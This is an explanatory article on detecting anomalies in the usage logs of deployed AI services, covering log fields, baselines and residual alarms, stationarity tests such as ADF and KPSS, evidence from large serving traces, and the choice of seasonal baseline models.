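# Time-series anomaly detection in the usage logs of deployed AI systems, and its stationarity assumptions

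## What the logs record and how a baseline raises an alarm

Time-series anomaly detection models how a sequence of measurements normally behaves and flags later values that are unlikely under that model. Engineers use it on factory sensors, card payments and computer networks. A company that runs an AI system can use it on its usage logs, which record how many requests arrive, how much text the model processes and how much computing that takes. Measurements that a running system records about itself are called telemetry, a term that here excludes the text of prompts and answers. An operator who knows what telemetry looks like in a normal week can notice an abnormal week without reading anybody's conversations. The comparison only works if usage would have stayed roughly the same had nothing gone wrong.

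The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an account of the wider field in March 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had held three workshops the year before and reviewed 87 papers. From these Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew six categories of monitoring:

- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
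- operational (is the service consistent across its infrastructure?)
- human factors (is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good?)
- security (is it safe against attack and misuse?)
- compliance (does it follow the relevant rules?)
- large-scale impacts (does it promote human flourishing?)

Usage logs mostly provide information about functionality, operations and security. Practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, and one remarked that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Rao and colleagues also list telemetry as underused, but they quote only one attendee in support. Their evidence consists of workshop notes and excerpts from papers, so it shows what practitioners find hard but not how well any method works. They add that useful research may already exist outside AI under other names. This is certainly true of alarms on streams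 of measurements, for which industrial statisticians have published rules since the 1920s.

### One request, one record

When a customer's software calls a large language model, it sends a prompt and an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. The service then adds a line to its log. The record below is invented, but all its fields except the key come from a trace published with *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026). The trace covers 6.12 billion requests to one commercial platform over twelve months. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process and generate.

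| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | 2026-03-10 14:02:07 | When the request began |
| Completion time | 2026-03-10 14:02:12 | When the answer ended |
| Account | user-2291 | An anonymous customer number |
| API key | key-0417 | The credential that came with the request |
| Model | chat-large-2 | The model that answered |
| Input tokens | 2,400 | Length of the prompt |
| Cached tokens | 2,048 | Part of the prompt that needed no fresh processing |
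| Output tokens | 180 | Length of the answer |
| Time to first token | 0.4 seconds | Wait before the answer started |
| Serving instance | instance-31 | The running copy of the model that did the work |

A model first processes the whole prompt and stores the intermediate results, then generates the answer one token at a time. If an earlier request began with the same text, the system can reuse the stored results, and the reused part appears in the log as cached tokens. Nixon and colleagues found that the time to first token grows mainly with the length of the prompt and the total duration with the length of the answer, while caching shortens the time to first token most for long prompts. The expected value of one field therefore depends on others. If the time to first token doubles while prompt lengths and cached shares stay the same, the cause is probably the machines rather than the customers.

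The same term can also cover different quantities. The *Gen AI* attribute list from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the names of telemetry fields, counts cached tokens as part of the input total. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, through which customers retrieve their own usage, reports uncached and cached input separately. The request in the table has 2,400 input tokens under the first convention and 352 uncached input tokens under the second. An engineer who switched from the first convention to the second partway through a series would record an 85% drop with no change in usage.

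Computing and network measurements come from the machines, each of which can report every few seconds how busy its processors are, how much memory and electricity it uses, and how many bytes pass through its network connection. These readings usually cover many requests at once, so engineers have to match them to the request log by time and serving instance. This is difficult when logging is fragmented across distributed infrastructure, which Rao and colleagues name as a barrier to operational monitoring. Each part of a system keeps its own log, and, citing work on AI agents, they add that communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every part at one instant. A two-second mismatch does little harm to an hourly total but can ruin a comparison between a burst of requests and a spike in power draw.

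### From records to time series

An operator turns records into a time series by dividing time into equal intervals and summing or averaging the values in each. The large providers do this for their customers. Anthropic offers intervals of a minute, an hour or a day and can group the figures by key, workspace or model. Its figures typically appear within five minutes of a request, so a customer's alarm based on them will usually lag by about that much. OpenAI's *Usage* endpoints also return counts of requests and tokens for each interval, by key, user, project or model.

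Even ready-made totals can be misread, because an interval may not cover a full day. A sample response from OpenAI contains one interval with 470 requests, 141,201 input tokens and 9,756 output tokens, or about 300 tokens in and 21 out per request. The interval lasts 6 hours and 29 minutes and ends at midnight UTC. Anyone who took it for a full day would underestimate the hourly rate by nearly three quarters.

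The same records yield a series for each key, each model and the whole service, and a change that is obvious at one level can be invisible at another. The platform that Nixon and colleagues studied handled an average of roughly 700,000 requests an hour. If one key there had gone from 1,000 requests an hour to 3,000, the total would have risen by 0.3%, too little to notice. A slight slowdown across every machine would disappear in the noise of any single key but could still stand out in the average over all keys. Monitoring every level is possible but multiplies the work, since one series per user on that platform would have meant 314,970 series.

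Gaps in the logs make the series built from them incomplete. Usage from the Workbench, Anthropic's console for trying out prompts, has no API key attached, so if an organisation uses the Workbench, its per-key series do not add up to its total usage. The platform in the year-long trace logged cached tokens only for the final two months, too short a period to show how caching normally varies over a year.

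### From baseline to alarm

After the operator subtracts the regular daily and weekly patterns, a hypothetical API key averages 1,000 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 158.

The operator starts by choosing a normal period, say eight weeks in which a review found nothing wrong, and fits a baseline to it. A baseline is a statistical model of normal telemetry, and the simplest one consists of just the two numbers above. It yields a prediction for the coming hour, 1,000 requests. Suppose 1,600 arrive. The observed value minus the prediction is 600, and dividing by 158 gives a residual of 3.8. If the operator has set the threshold at 3, which corresponds to 1,474 requests, this hour raises an alarm. An hour with 1,300 requests would have had a residual of 1.9 and raised none. (Why 3, and what other rules there are, is a separate matter.)

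The next step after an alarm is an investigation. Somebody checks which model the extra requests went to, whether prompts became longer, and whether usage on other keys changed at the same time, and perhaps calls the customer. This step is often missing. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop attendee who found it unclear what the plan is once an anomaly turns up, and others asked for agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review.

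The alarm establishes only that the hour was unlike the normal period, not that the difference is harmful. The absence of an alarm does not rule out misuse either. If a thief was already using the key during those eight weeks, the stolen traffic is part of the baseline, and its continuation looks normal. Honest customers can also trigger alarms when their usage differs from the baseline. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring*, a catalogue entry on the technique, lists as a limitation that a baseline may not capture the legitimate diversity of usage. The entry also puts false positive rates at "often 20-40%", but without citing a source or specifying what the percentage is a share of, so the figure is of little use.

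### What has to stay the same

The 1,000, the 158 and the threshold all describe how the key behaved over an earlier eight-week period. They apply to the next hour only if the key still behaves that way. Statisticians call this condition stationarity, and it has a strict and a weak form.

A series is strictly stationary if the joint distribution of any collection of its values never depends on time. Write X_t for the number of requests in hour t. For any hours t₁, …, t_k and any shift h, the counts (X_{t₁}, …, X_{t_k}) must then have the same joint distribution as (X_{t₁+h}, …, X_{t_k+h}). Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity*, a page of teaching notes, describes this as too strict for day-to-day use and turns to the weak form, also known as second-order stationarity. It has three conditions:

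- **A constant mean.** The key averages 1,000 requests an hour in March and still does in September. If the customer's business grows and the average moves to 1,200, a perfectly ordinary hour has a residual of about 1.3.
- **A constant variance.** The average could stay at 1,000 while the customer starts sending work in batches and the standard deviation goes from 158 to 300. Hours above 1,474 then stop being rare.
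- **An autocovariance that does not depend on time.** Autocovariance measures how values a fixed number of hours apart vary together. Suppose a busy hour used to follow a busy hour, and after a change to the customer's scheduling software a busy hour tends to precede a quiet one. The mean and variance may be just what they were, and the series has changed all the same.

A weakly stationary series can still change in ways that affect how often an alarm sounds. Suppose that each hour in spring brings either 842 or 1,158 requests with equal probability, while each hour in autumn brings 921 requests with probability 80% and 1,316 with probability 20%. All hours are independent. Both seasons have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 158, so the series is weakly stationary across the year. But an alarm set at 1,300 requests would never sound in spring and would sound about once every five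 hours in autumn.

Raw request counts are rarely even weakly stationary, because usage drops at night and rises as businesses grow. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, states that a series with a trend or seasonality is not stationary. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* states that most forecasting methods assume only that mathematical transformations can make a series approximately stationary. In an alarm system, the baseline does this by accounting for the daily rhythm. The counts may rise every morning and fall every night, as long as the residuals left after removing that rhythm keep behaving as they did in the normal period.

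Neighbouring hours in a stationary series can still resemble each other. Independence is a separate assumption, under which the count in one hour gives no information about the count in any other. For the invented key, if counts follow a bell curve, about 16% of hours are busy, meaning they exceed 1,158 requests. If hours are independent, two busy hours in a row occur about 2.5% of the time. If half of all busy hours are followed by another, the figure is 8%, so an operator who assumed independence would underestimate how often this happens by a factor of about three.

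Autocorrelation measures that resemblance. It is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values, and ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the correlation between one hour and the next is 0.6, and there were 1,158 requests in the last hour, 158 above the average of 1,000. The best linear prediction for the next hour is 1,000 + 0.6 × 158, or about 1,095. A baseline without this adjustment will predict 1,000 and be wrong in the same direction for several hours in a row.

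Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Values are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, as with cards after a fair shuffle. Suppose a customer is on either a small plan or a large one, the operator does not know which, and for a given plan the hourly counts vary independently around its level. One high count makes the large plan more likely and so raises the expected count for every other hour, so the counts are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because their order carries no information. Counts are not exchangeable when busy hours tend to follow busy hours, because shuffling would destroy that pattern.

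If the coming hour's count is exchangeable with those of 999 past hours, and no two counts tie, the chance that it is the largest of the thousand is exactly one in a thousand, whatever the shape of the distribution. But exchangeability ignores the order of the hours. The developers of Yohou, a forecasting library, point out that a regression model which treats its rows as exchangeable cannot tell a changed process from a noisy one.

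### What operators hope to catch, and what metadata omits

Operators watch for drift, misuse and sabotage-like change. Drift is a change over time in inputs, usage or system behaviour without any intent to harm, for example when a customer's prompts lengthen as its staff find new uses for the model. Misuse is use that breaks the provider's terms or the law, for instance when somebody steals a key or copies a model's outputs in bulk. A sabotage-like change degrades the system or diverts its resources as sabotage would, whatever the cause. Examples include processors that stay busy while few requests arrive, and one serving instance that slows down while its neighbours do not.

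Drift is hard to confirm even after someone notices it. Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the barriers to functionality monitoring because, according to research they cite, labels that mark a deployed system's outputs as right or wrong are often late, expensive or unavailable. An operator without these labels can tell that the data have changed but not whether the outputs got worse.

A jump from 1,000 to 1,600 requests an hour gives a residual of 3.8 whether the customer has launched a product, a thief has the key, or a fault is making the customer's software resend each request repeatedly. Other columns can help distinguish these causes, but some questions cannot be answered from metadata. OpenTelemetry keeps the text of prompts and answers in separate fields and marks them as likely to contain sensitive information, so an operator can store every count and none of the text.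 A request to summarise a lease and a request to write malware may then leave identical records, and a 180-token answer is logged the same way whether it is right or wrong.

Reading the text would help with much of this, but not all of it. Anthropic's tool Clio analyses patterns in conversations, but its developers acknowledge, in a passage Rao and colleagues quote, that it cannot definitively determine the intentions behind a user's request.

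Leaving the text out of usage logs reduces the privacy risk of monitoring but doesn't eliminate it, because metadata can still reveal what users did. The year-long trace has no prompts and doesn't mark which requests belong to the same conversation, but Nixon and colleagues inferred the conversations from the metadata. For each request, they searched the user's ten preceding requests for one to the same model and endpoint whose prompt and answer together were shorter than the new prompt, since a prompt that continues a conversation repeats the earlier prompt and answer and adds a further question. If several qualified, they chose the closest fit. Nobody checked these matches against real conversations, which the trace doesn't contain, so they remain estimates. Timestamps are also a privacy risk, because an outsider who combined them with details of an AI agent's activity could use them to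 help work out who its user is.

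## How AI usage logs behave, and how to test for stationarity

Production logs can partly answer whether usage stays the same for long enough to support a baseline. Three research groups have published studies of more than a billion requests each, among them Nixon and colleagues with their year-long trace. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, studied twelve models on Alibaba's cloud service, each for a week or a month. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, used logs from a global marketplace where customers choose among models from many developers. (They give the number of models as 55 in a table and 57 in the text.)

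| Study | Requests | Models | Period | Daily cycle in total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon and colleagues | 6.12 billion | 9,174 | April 2025 to April 2026 | Yes |
| Xiang and colleagues | 3.54 billion | 12 | Four months | Yes, model by model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.48 billion | 55 or 57 | Four months | Not pronounced |

### Changes over a year, a week and a day

On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, daily request volume rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and declined into early 2026. Traffic was heaviest on weekdays, in the afternoon and evening UTC. The number of models in daily use grew from under 100 to more than 400 before settling at a lower level. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1 dominated the early months, then lost share to newer models such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The median answer length fell from a few hundred tokens to under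 a hundred. The median prompt length was broadly stable in the monthly data, although the paper's introduction mentions a shift to longer prompts. The longer prompts came from customers who joined later.

One column of a usage log can stay stable while another drifts. Nixon and colleagues judged from a plot that the rate of requests to one popular DeepSeek model was bursty but roughly stationary over two months. During the same two months, the tokens processed per hour fell, and the platform ran fewer and fewer copies of the model. A baseline from the first week would have failed for tokens by the last week, though it would probably still have worked for requests.

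Xiang and colleagues computed the request rate and its burstiness in five-minute windows. They measured burstiness by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests (their standard deviation divided by their mean). This equals 1 for a Poisson process, in which requests arrive independently at a constant rate, and exceeds 1 when requests cluster. Rates peaked in the afternoon and dropped in the early morning. Burstiness did not follow this daily pattern. Requests to Alibaba's largest general-purpose model clustered on Monday and Tuesday but arrived steadily on Thursday and Friday. Prompt and answer lengths also changed within a day, sometimes in opposite directions. Between midnight and afternoon, prompts to a mid-sized model grew by 13% on average while its answers shrank by 18%.

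A few customers seem to cause much of this. Of the 2,412 clients of a smaller model, 29 sent 90% of the requests. Over 48 hours, the largest clients changed little except in how many requests they sent, so the averages moved when those clients' shares of requests changed. Suppose one client sends 500-token prompts and everyone else sends 2,000-token prompts. If that client's share of requests goes from 20% to 50%, the average prompt shrinks from 1,700 tokens to 1,250, although no client has changed its prompts. Xiang and colleagues call their account causal, but their evidence is that the timing matches.

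### Why one platform has a daily cycle and another does not

Zhang and colleagues found no pronounced daily cycle in total request volume and attribute this to the platform's global coverage. This is plausible, but global coverage flattens the total only if customers are spread fairly evenly across time zones. For example, if two equally large groups of customers live twelve hours apart and each group's usage follows a smooth daily wave, the two waves cancel out. Alibaba's service is also worldwide, yet usage of its models follows strong daily cycles.

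Platforms also differ in how many requests come from people at work. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million requests to an AI agent platform at the Chinese company Ant Group. Tasks that users started followed the working day, while the 36% of tasks that began automatically were spread more evenly across the day. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a daily cycle in interactive requests at Microsoft but none in batch jobs, whose rate stayed stable through the week. Total requests to a platform that mostly runs scheduled jobs could therefore stay flat even if all its customers were in one time zone.

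The variance can follow a cycle even when the total is flat. On the marketplace, the burstiness of requests within five-minute windows rose and fell daily in every group of models, and second-to-second fluctuations were smallest around midday and largest late at night. A single standard deviation for all hours would be too large for part of the day and too small for the rest.

The relation between two columns of a log can also follow a cycle. On weekday nights, requests to Ant Group's platform fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but the power draw of its graphics processors (GPUs) stayed at 80%, so power per request was at least 4.5 times as high at night as during the day. An operator who treats busy GPUs with few requests as a sign of sabotage would therefore suspect it every weekday night.

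Whether a usage log is stationary depends on the length of the period. *Simple is Better* (2026), a paper on request scheduling, describes request rates in its traces as relatively stable over an hour. Over a year, the mix of requests can change substantially. *AGFT* (2025) reports that requests in which neither the prompt nor the answer dominates made up 52.7% of a Microsoft Azure workload in 2023 and 8.3% in 2024.

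### Which assumption each pattern breaks

An operator makes several assumptions by using the simplest baseline for the invented API key and treating the hours as independent and the counts as bell-shaped. Each pattern in the table violates a different assumption.

| Pattern | What it could look like on the key | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | The average grows by 50 requests an hour each month | The mean is constant |
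| Seasonality | Before any adjustment, afternoons average 1,400 and nights 600 | One prediction fits every hour |
| Regime change | The customer launches a product, and the average moves to 3,000 for good | The normal period still describes the present |
| Changing variance | The standard deviation is 158 on weekdays and 300 at weekends | A residual of 3 is equally unusual at any time |
| Autocorrelation | A busy hour tends to follow a busy hour | Each hour is independent evidence |
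| Heavy tails | Once every few months an honest batch job brings 5,000 requests in an hour | Large residuals are as rare as under a bell curve |

Autocorrelation and heavy tails both occur in practice and are compatible with stationarity, so a series can pass every stationarity test and still make an alarm rule unreliable. Reddy, Palak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Greenferencing*, found high correlation between neighbouring intervals in week-long Azure traces at several interval lengths. Part of this correlation probably comes from the daily cycle, since neighbouring intervals fall at similar times of day, and a baseline that accounts for the cycle would remove that part. But Nixon and colleagues also found that busy and quiet spells of individual models tend to persist.

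Usage logs can also have heavy tails. Even in the steadiest group of models on the marketplace, the busiest 5% of seconds accounted for nearly 9.5% of requests. Xiang and colleagues fitted the longest prompts with a Pareto distribution, whose tail can be so heavy that the variance is infinite, and weak stationarity is not defined for a series with infinite variance.

Regime changes don't always have a clear date. A new model may take over traffic gradually, because customers keep using versions they have already tested. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found older DeepSeek and Qwen models still in use after newer releases. Their data are a snapshot, so they don't show how quickly customers moved.

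A jump can also be part of a stationary process. In *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution*, Katageri, Rani and Sengupta (2026) simulated traffic that switches at random between 50 and 120 requests a second. If the switching probabilities never change, the series is stationary in the long run, because both rates are part of its normal behaviour. An operator who defined normal traffic from a period with only the lower rate would mistake the first switch for a regime change.

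### The augmented Dickey-Fuller test

Two standard tests check one part of the problem, whether a series keeps returning to a fixed level. Let X_t again be the number of requests in hour t, and suppose that X_t = c + φX_{t−1} + e_t, where c is a constant and e_t is a new random shock each hour. If φ is 0.6, a surplus of 158 requests shrinks to an expected 95 in the next hour and 57 in the one after. If φ is 1, which statisticians call a unit root, the surplus is not expected to shrink. The series then wanders like a random walk, and its variance grows without limit. If the series has a standard deviation of 158 and φ is 0.6, the shocks have a standard deviation of about 126. With a unit root, shocks of that size would add up to a standard deviation of about 1,260 after 100 hours.

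The null hypothesis of the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test is that the series has a unit root. The analyst keeps this hypothesis unless the data are clearly incompatible with it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the model in terms of hourly changes, ΔX_t = X_t − X_{t−1}. The regression is ΔX_t = α + βt + γX_{t−1} + δ₁ΔX_{t−1} + … + δ_pΔX_{t−p} + ε_t. In the simple model above, γ equals φ − 1. A unit root means γ = 0, and a pull back towards the average means γ < 0.
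2. Decide which terms to include. The βt term allows for a steady trend. The lagged changes, which make the test "augmented", absorb autocorrelation that would otherwise distort the result.
3. Estimate the regression by least squares and divide the estimate of γ by its standard error.
4. Compare this ratio with special critical values, because under a unit root it doesn't follow the usual bell curve. Without a trend term the 5% critical value in a long series is about −2.86, where a one-sided test on a bell curve would use −1.64. Only a ratio below −2.86 rejects the unit root.

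*Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (2026) reports a typical failure to reject a unit root, with a ratio of −1.37 over 1,992 observations of the index. For the invented key with a φ of 0.6, eight weeks of hourly counts would give a ratio of around −18, which clearly rejects a unit root. A single day of counts from the same key would give only about −2.4, which is too weak to reject one. So a failure to reject may mean that the series has a unit root, or just that it is short.

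### The KPSS test

The KPSS test, which has its name from the initials of Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the series is stationary. Its model splits the series into a level, random noise and, optionally, a trend. Under the null hypothesis the level is constant, and under the alternative it follows a random walk. The steps are:

1. Subtract the average, or a fitted trend line, from every value.
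2. Keep a running total S_t of the differences.
3. Compute ΣS_t² / (T²σ̂²), where T is the number of observations and σ̂² is an estimate of the variance that includes the effect of autocorrelation up to a chosen number of lags.
4. Reject stationarity at the 5% level if the result exceeds 0.463 (for a constant level without a trend).

If the level is constant, positive and negative differences soon cancel and the running total stays fairly small. If the key's average instead moves from 1,000 to 1,200 halfway through eight weeks, the overall average is 1,100. The differences then average −100 for the first four weeks, and the running total falls to about −67,000 before it recovers. With seven lags in σ̂² and otherwise independent hours, the statistic is about 11, compared with typically less than 0.2 for a series with a constant level.

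Because the null hypotheses are opposite, analysts often run both tests and read the results together.

| ADF: unit root | KPSS: stationarity | Usual reading | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Not rejected | The series returns to a stable level | Check for cycles and changes in variance, which both tests can miss |
| Not rejected | Rejected | A unit root, or a large break | Look for a launch or migration, and model the changes from hour to hour if there is none |
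| Rejected | Rejected | Neither a random walk nor a constant level, often a trend or a modest break | Account for the trend or break, then test again |
| Not rejected | Not rejected | Too little information | Collect a longer series |

The combined result of the ADF and KPSS tests often depends on the analyst's settings, such as the significance level. *ASRI* (2026), which proposes a risk index for cryptocurrency markets, classifies the index as stationary with an ADF p-value of 0.001 and a KPSS statistic of 0.65. The two tests agree at the 1% level, where the KPSS critical value is 0.739. They conflict at the 5% level, where the critical value is 0.463, because the ADF test rejects a unit root and the KPSS test rejects stationarity. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that the KPSS test rejects stationarity too often when a series is strongly autocorrelated, as usage logs tend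 to be, and treats the two tests as complementary diagnostics rather than decisive tests.

### Breaks and cycles that mislead the tests

The economist Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that a single lasting break in an otherwise stationary series biases Dickey-Fuller tests towards finding a unit root. For example, suppose the invented key's hourly values are independent, but their average jumps halfway through the eight weeks, and both tests use seven lags. If the average jumps from 1,000 to 1,200, the ADF ratio is about −6 and the KPSS statistic about 11, so ADF rejects a unit root and KPSS rejects stationarity. If it jumps from 1,000 to 3,000, the ADF ratio is about −1 and the KPSS statistic about 14, so only KPSS rejects, as it would for a random walk.

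Yet this key is stable both before and after the jump. The regression fails because the overall average is now 2,000. Counts stay below that average for four weeks and above it for the next four, so they appear never to return to it. An operator who believed the result would wrongly conclude that the key has no normal level, when it had one before the launch and another after it. If the launch date is known, the operator can test each side separately, or add a variable to the regression that is 0 before the launch and 1 after it and use critical values made for that case.

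A daily cycle can have the opposite effect, making the series look stable even though its mean changes by the hour. If the key averages 1,400 requests in the afternoon and 600 at night, the running total in the KPSS test returns to about zero every day, so the statistic stays small, and the ADF test usually rejects a unit root. Both tests can also miss a change in variance because they test the level.

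### Comparing two windows

A more general check is to compare the whole distribution of values in one period with that in another. Zhang and colleagues split their counts of requests per second into 300-second windows and used two measures to compare each window with the next.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two windows, where a cumulative distribution gives the share of values at or below each possible count. The statistic lies between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it equals the area between the two cumulative curves.

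These measures can detect changes that don't affect the mean or variance. For example, the key described earlier received either 842 or 1,158 requests an hour in spring, and either 921 (80% of the time) or 1,316 in autumn. The KS statistic is 0.5, because half of the spring hours and none of the autumn hours have 900 requests or fewer. The Wasserstein distance is about 142 requests.

The KS statistic and the Wasserstein distance also complement each other. If a key went from exactly 1,000 requests every hour to exactly 1,001, the KS statistic would be 1, its maximum, and it would still be 1 if the key went to 3,000 instead. The Wasserstein distance would be 1 request in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

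On the marketplace, both measures were largest for dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Both were low for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models attract more varied uses because they are cheap and fast. But the Wasserstein distance is measured in requests, so unless it is corrected for volume, it is larger for busier models even when the relative change is the same. A model with very little traffic has a count of zero in most seconds, which keeps both measures low however erratic its usage is.

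Comparing adjacent windows also misses slow change, even though Zhang and colleagues present it as a measure of long-term shifts. Usage that doubles steadily over 30 days grows by less than 0.01% from one five-minute window to the next. To detect such growth, an operator has to compare current data with data from the same hours of the day in a fixed earlier period, so that the daily cycle doesn't look like a shift.

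For two windows of 300 independent values each, a KS statistic above about 0.11 is significant at the 5% level. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.6, the 300 values in each window contain roughly as much information about the mean as 75 independent ones, and a cut-off near 0.22 would be more reasonable. Very large samples also make trivial differences significant. Xiang and colleagues fitted three standard distributions to the gaps between requests and got tiny p-values for all of them, so they used the p-values only to rank the fits.

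### Stable residuals as the working assumption

A detector can work on logs like these if the residuals are stable once the baseline has accounted for known causes of change. The key that averages 1,400 requests in the afternoon and 600 at night has a standard deviation of 158 around each average. A count of 1,200 therefore has a residual of −1.3 standard deviations in the afternoon and 3.8 at night. The residuals have a constant mean even though the counts don't, and one threshold can serve for both times of day.

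Known causes of change in usage logs include the hour, the weekday, product launches and the mix of customers. Accounting for the customer mix is promising because Xiang and colleagues found that most large clients were stable in prompt length and burstiness. Separate baselines for these clients could have stable residuals even while the platform's averages move. The residuals still need the same checks as any other series, including whether their variance changes with the time of day, as burstiness did on the marketplace.

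Adjusting a baseline for a cause of usage also makes it less able to detect anomalies in that cause. Suppose a baseline predicts the number of tokens from the number of requests. If a thief doubles the requests on an API key and sends prompts of ordinary length, the predicted and observed token counts both double, and the residual stays near zero. The operator would need a second baseline, for the number of requests, to detect the theft.

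Some changes in usage have no known cause. In *Prism*, Yu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied traces from two inference providers and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. The set of models in use changed between 54 and 766 times an hour, depending on the trace, and request patterns shifted abruptly with no discernible trigger. Sudden bursts after long idle periods may be normal for a rarely used model, so the baseline has to allow for them.

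No test on past data can show that the residuals will stay stable. A key's usage can pass every check in this section and still change the next day, when its owner launches a product. Relying on a baseline for next month therefore also requires evidence from outside the series, such as knowing that the customer plans no migration and the provider plans no new model. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, months of data would have supported a growth trend fitted in the summer of 2025, but volume was falling by early 2026.

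## Fitting a baseline to normal usage

Before choosing a statistical model, the operator decides whose usage to count, what quantity to measure, over what interval, and how far back to look. These decisions partly determine whether the residuals are stable.

### Whose usage, and over what interval

An operator can fit a baseline to one API key, an organisation with several keys, a group of similar accounts, one model or the whole service. A single key is the natural unit for detecting theft, since a thief usually has only one. But if a customer routinely replaces its keys for security, the old key's series falls to zero and the new key has no history, while the organisation's total stays the same. The series for a model can show a fault in that model, but it also changes whenever customers switch to a newer release.

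Small accounts are hard to model individually. An account that averages two requests an hour may send ten in an hour of normal use. Pooling 500 such accounts gives a series of 1,000 requests an hour in which individual habits average out, but it would also hide a theft from any one of them. Xiang and colleagues found that a few large clients can send most of a model's requests, so an operator could give each of those clients its own baseline and pool the rest. Individual baselines would cover less of the traffic to DeepSeek-R1 on Alibaba's service, where the ten largest of 25,913 clients sent only half of the requests.

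Long intervals are better for detecting small, lasting changes. Suppose usage of the invented key rises by 100 requests an hour and stays there. Each hourly residual increases by only 0.6. Over a day, the excess is 2,400 requests. If hours are independent, daily totals have a standard deviation of 774, so the daily residual increases by 3.1. Autocorrelation weakens this advantage. If the correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.6 and decays geometrically, the daily standard deviation is about 1,490, so the daily residual increases by 1.6.

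Short intervals are better for detecting bursts. If 400 extra requests arrive within 20 minutes, the count in those minutes rises from about 17 a minute to 37. The same burst adds 2.5 to the hourly residual and 0.5 to the daily one. An operator can monitor minutes, hours and days at once, but each additional series adds false alarms.

### Counts and ratios

Ratios can help distinguish a change in the kind of traffic from a change in its volume. Suppose an API key normally accounts for 1,000 requests an hour with answers averaging 180 tokens, or 180,000 output tokens. If that total doubles, the key may be handling twice as many requests of the usual kind, or the usual number with answers twice as long. Output tokens per request would stay at 180 in the first case and rise to 360 in the second.

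A ratio such as tokens per answer is noisier when there are fewer requests. Xiang and colleagues found that answer lengths closely follow an exponential distribution for most of the language models they examined, and the standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean. If answers average 180 tokens and their lengths are independent, the hourly average has a standard deviation of about 6 tokens with 1,000 requests and 57 tokens with ten. A fixed limit of 200 tokens would suit the busy hour but cause frequent false alarms in quiet ones, so the operator has to divide each deviation by a standard deviation that depends on the number of requests.

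A change of task can also fail to show up in output tokens per request. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier to sort 100,000 marketplace requests by task. Most answers had fewer than 300 tokens whatever the task, but prompts about law or finance clustered at particular lengths, while those for creative writing and role-playing varied widely in length. An operator looking for a change of task would probably learn more from the full distribution of prompt lengths than from output tokens or the average prompt length.

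### How much history to include

Each of the 168 hours in a week may have its own normal level. If the operator estimates a separate average for each one, eight weeks of logs provide eight values per average, so each average has a standard error of 56 requests (158/√8). A full year of logs reduces the standard error to 22 requests.

Older data reflect an earlier level of usage. If usage of the key grows by 50 requests an hour each month, an eight-week average lags the current level by about 46 requests an hour, and a one-year average lags it by 300. The operator can add a trend to the model, but this helps only as long as the growth continues. The operator can also use a model with 24 hourly effects and separate day-of-week effects, which has 30 parameters instead of 168 and so needs less history. This works only if Saturday's usage rises and falls at the same times as Tuesday's.

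The fitting period also has to include the conditions in which the baseline will be used. Eight weeks in spring don't include the Christmas holiday, so a baseline fitted to them would make the quiet days in late December look like a sudden collapse in usage.

### The main families of models

Write X_t for the number of requests in hour t, as before, and X̂_t for the baseline's prediction. The simplest seasonal model predicts **the same hour last week**:

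X̂_t = X_{t−168}

Using last week's value as the prediction requires only one week of data and no fitting. The predictions are noisy, because last week's value had its own random deviation. If the two weeks are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 223 (158 × √2), so a surplus of 600 requests is 2.7 standard deviations instead of 3.8. Misuse also enters the baseline after a week. If a thief used the key last Tuesday and then stopped, legitimate usage this Tuesday looks like a sharp drop.

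Grafana, a company that makes monitoring software, uses a smoothed version to warn customers about changes in their usage. According to Grafana's *Create anomaly alerts*, the software compares an average over 6, 12 or 24 hours with limits derived from the same time a week earlier. Even after a steady week, the limits have a minimum width of 2% to 10%, depending on the sensitivity setting.

**Seasonal decomposition** splits the series into a slowly changing level, a repeating pattern and a remainder:

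X_t = T_t + S_t + R_t

The operator can estimate T_t with a moving average over a full week, which cancels the daily and weekly pattern. Subtracting T_t from the counts and averaging the result for each hour of the week gives S_t. The operator then monitors the remainder, R_t. If daily swings grow in proportion to usage, decomposing the logarithm of the counts works better, because the pattern then represents percentage changes. A moving average centred on the current hour would require data from the next few days, so a live system has to extend the last known trend instead.

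**Exponential smoothing** updates the level and the pattern after every observation, in proportion to the prediction error:

X̂_t = ℓ_{t−1} + S_{t−168}

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t−1} + α(X_t − X̂_t)

S_t = S_{t−168} + γ(X_t − X̂_t)

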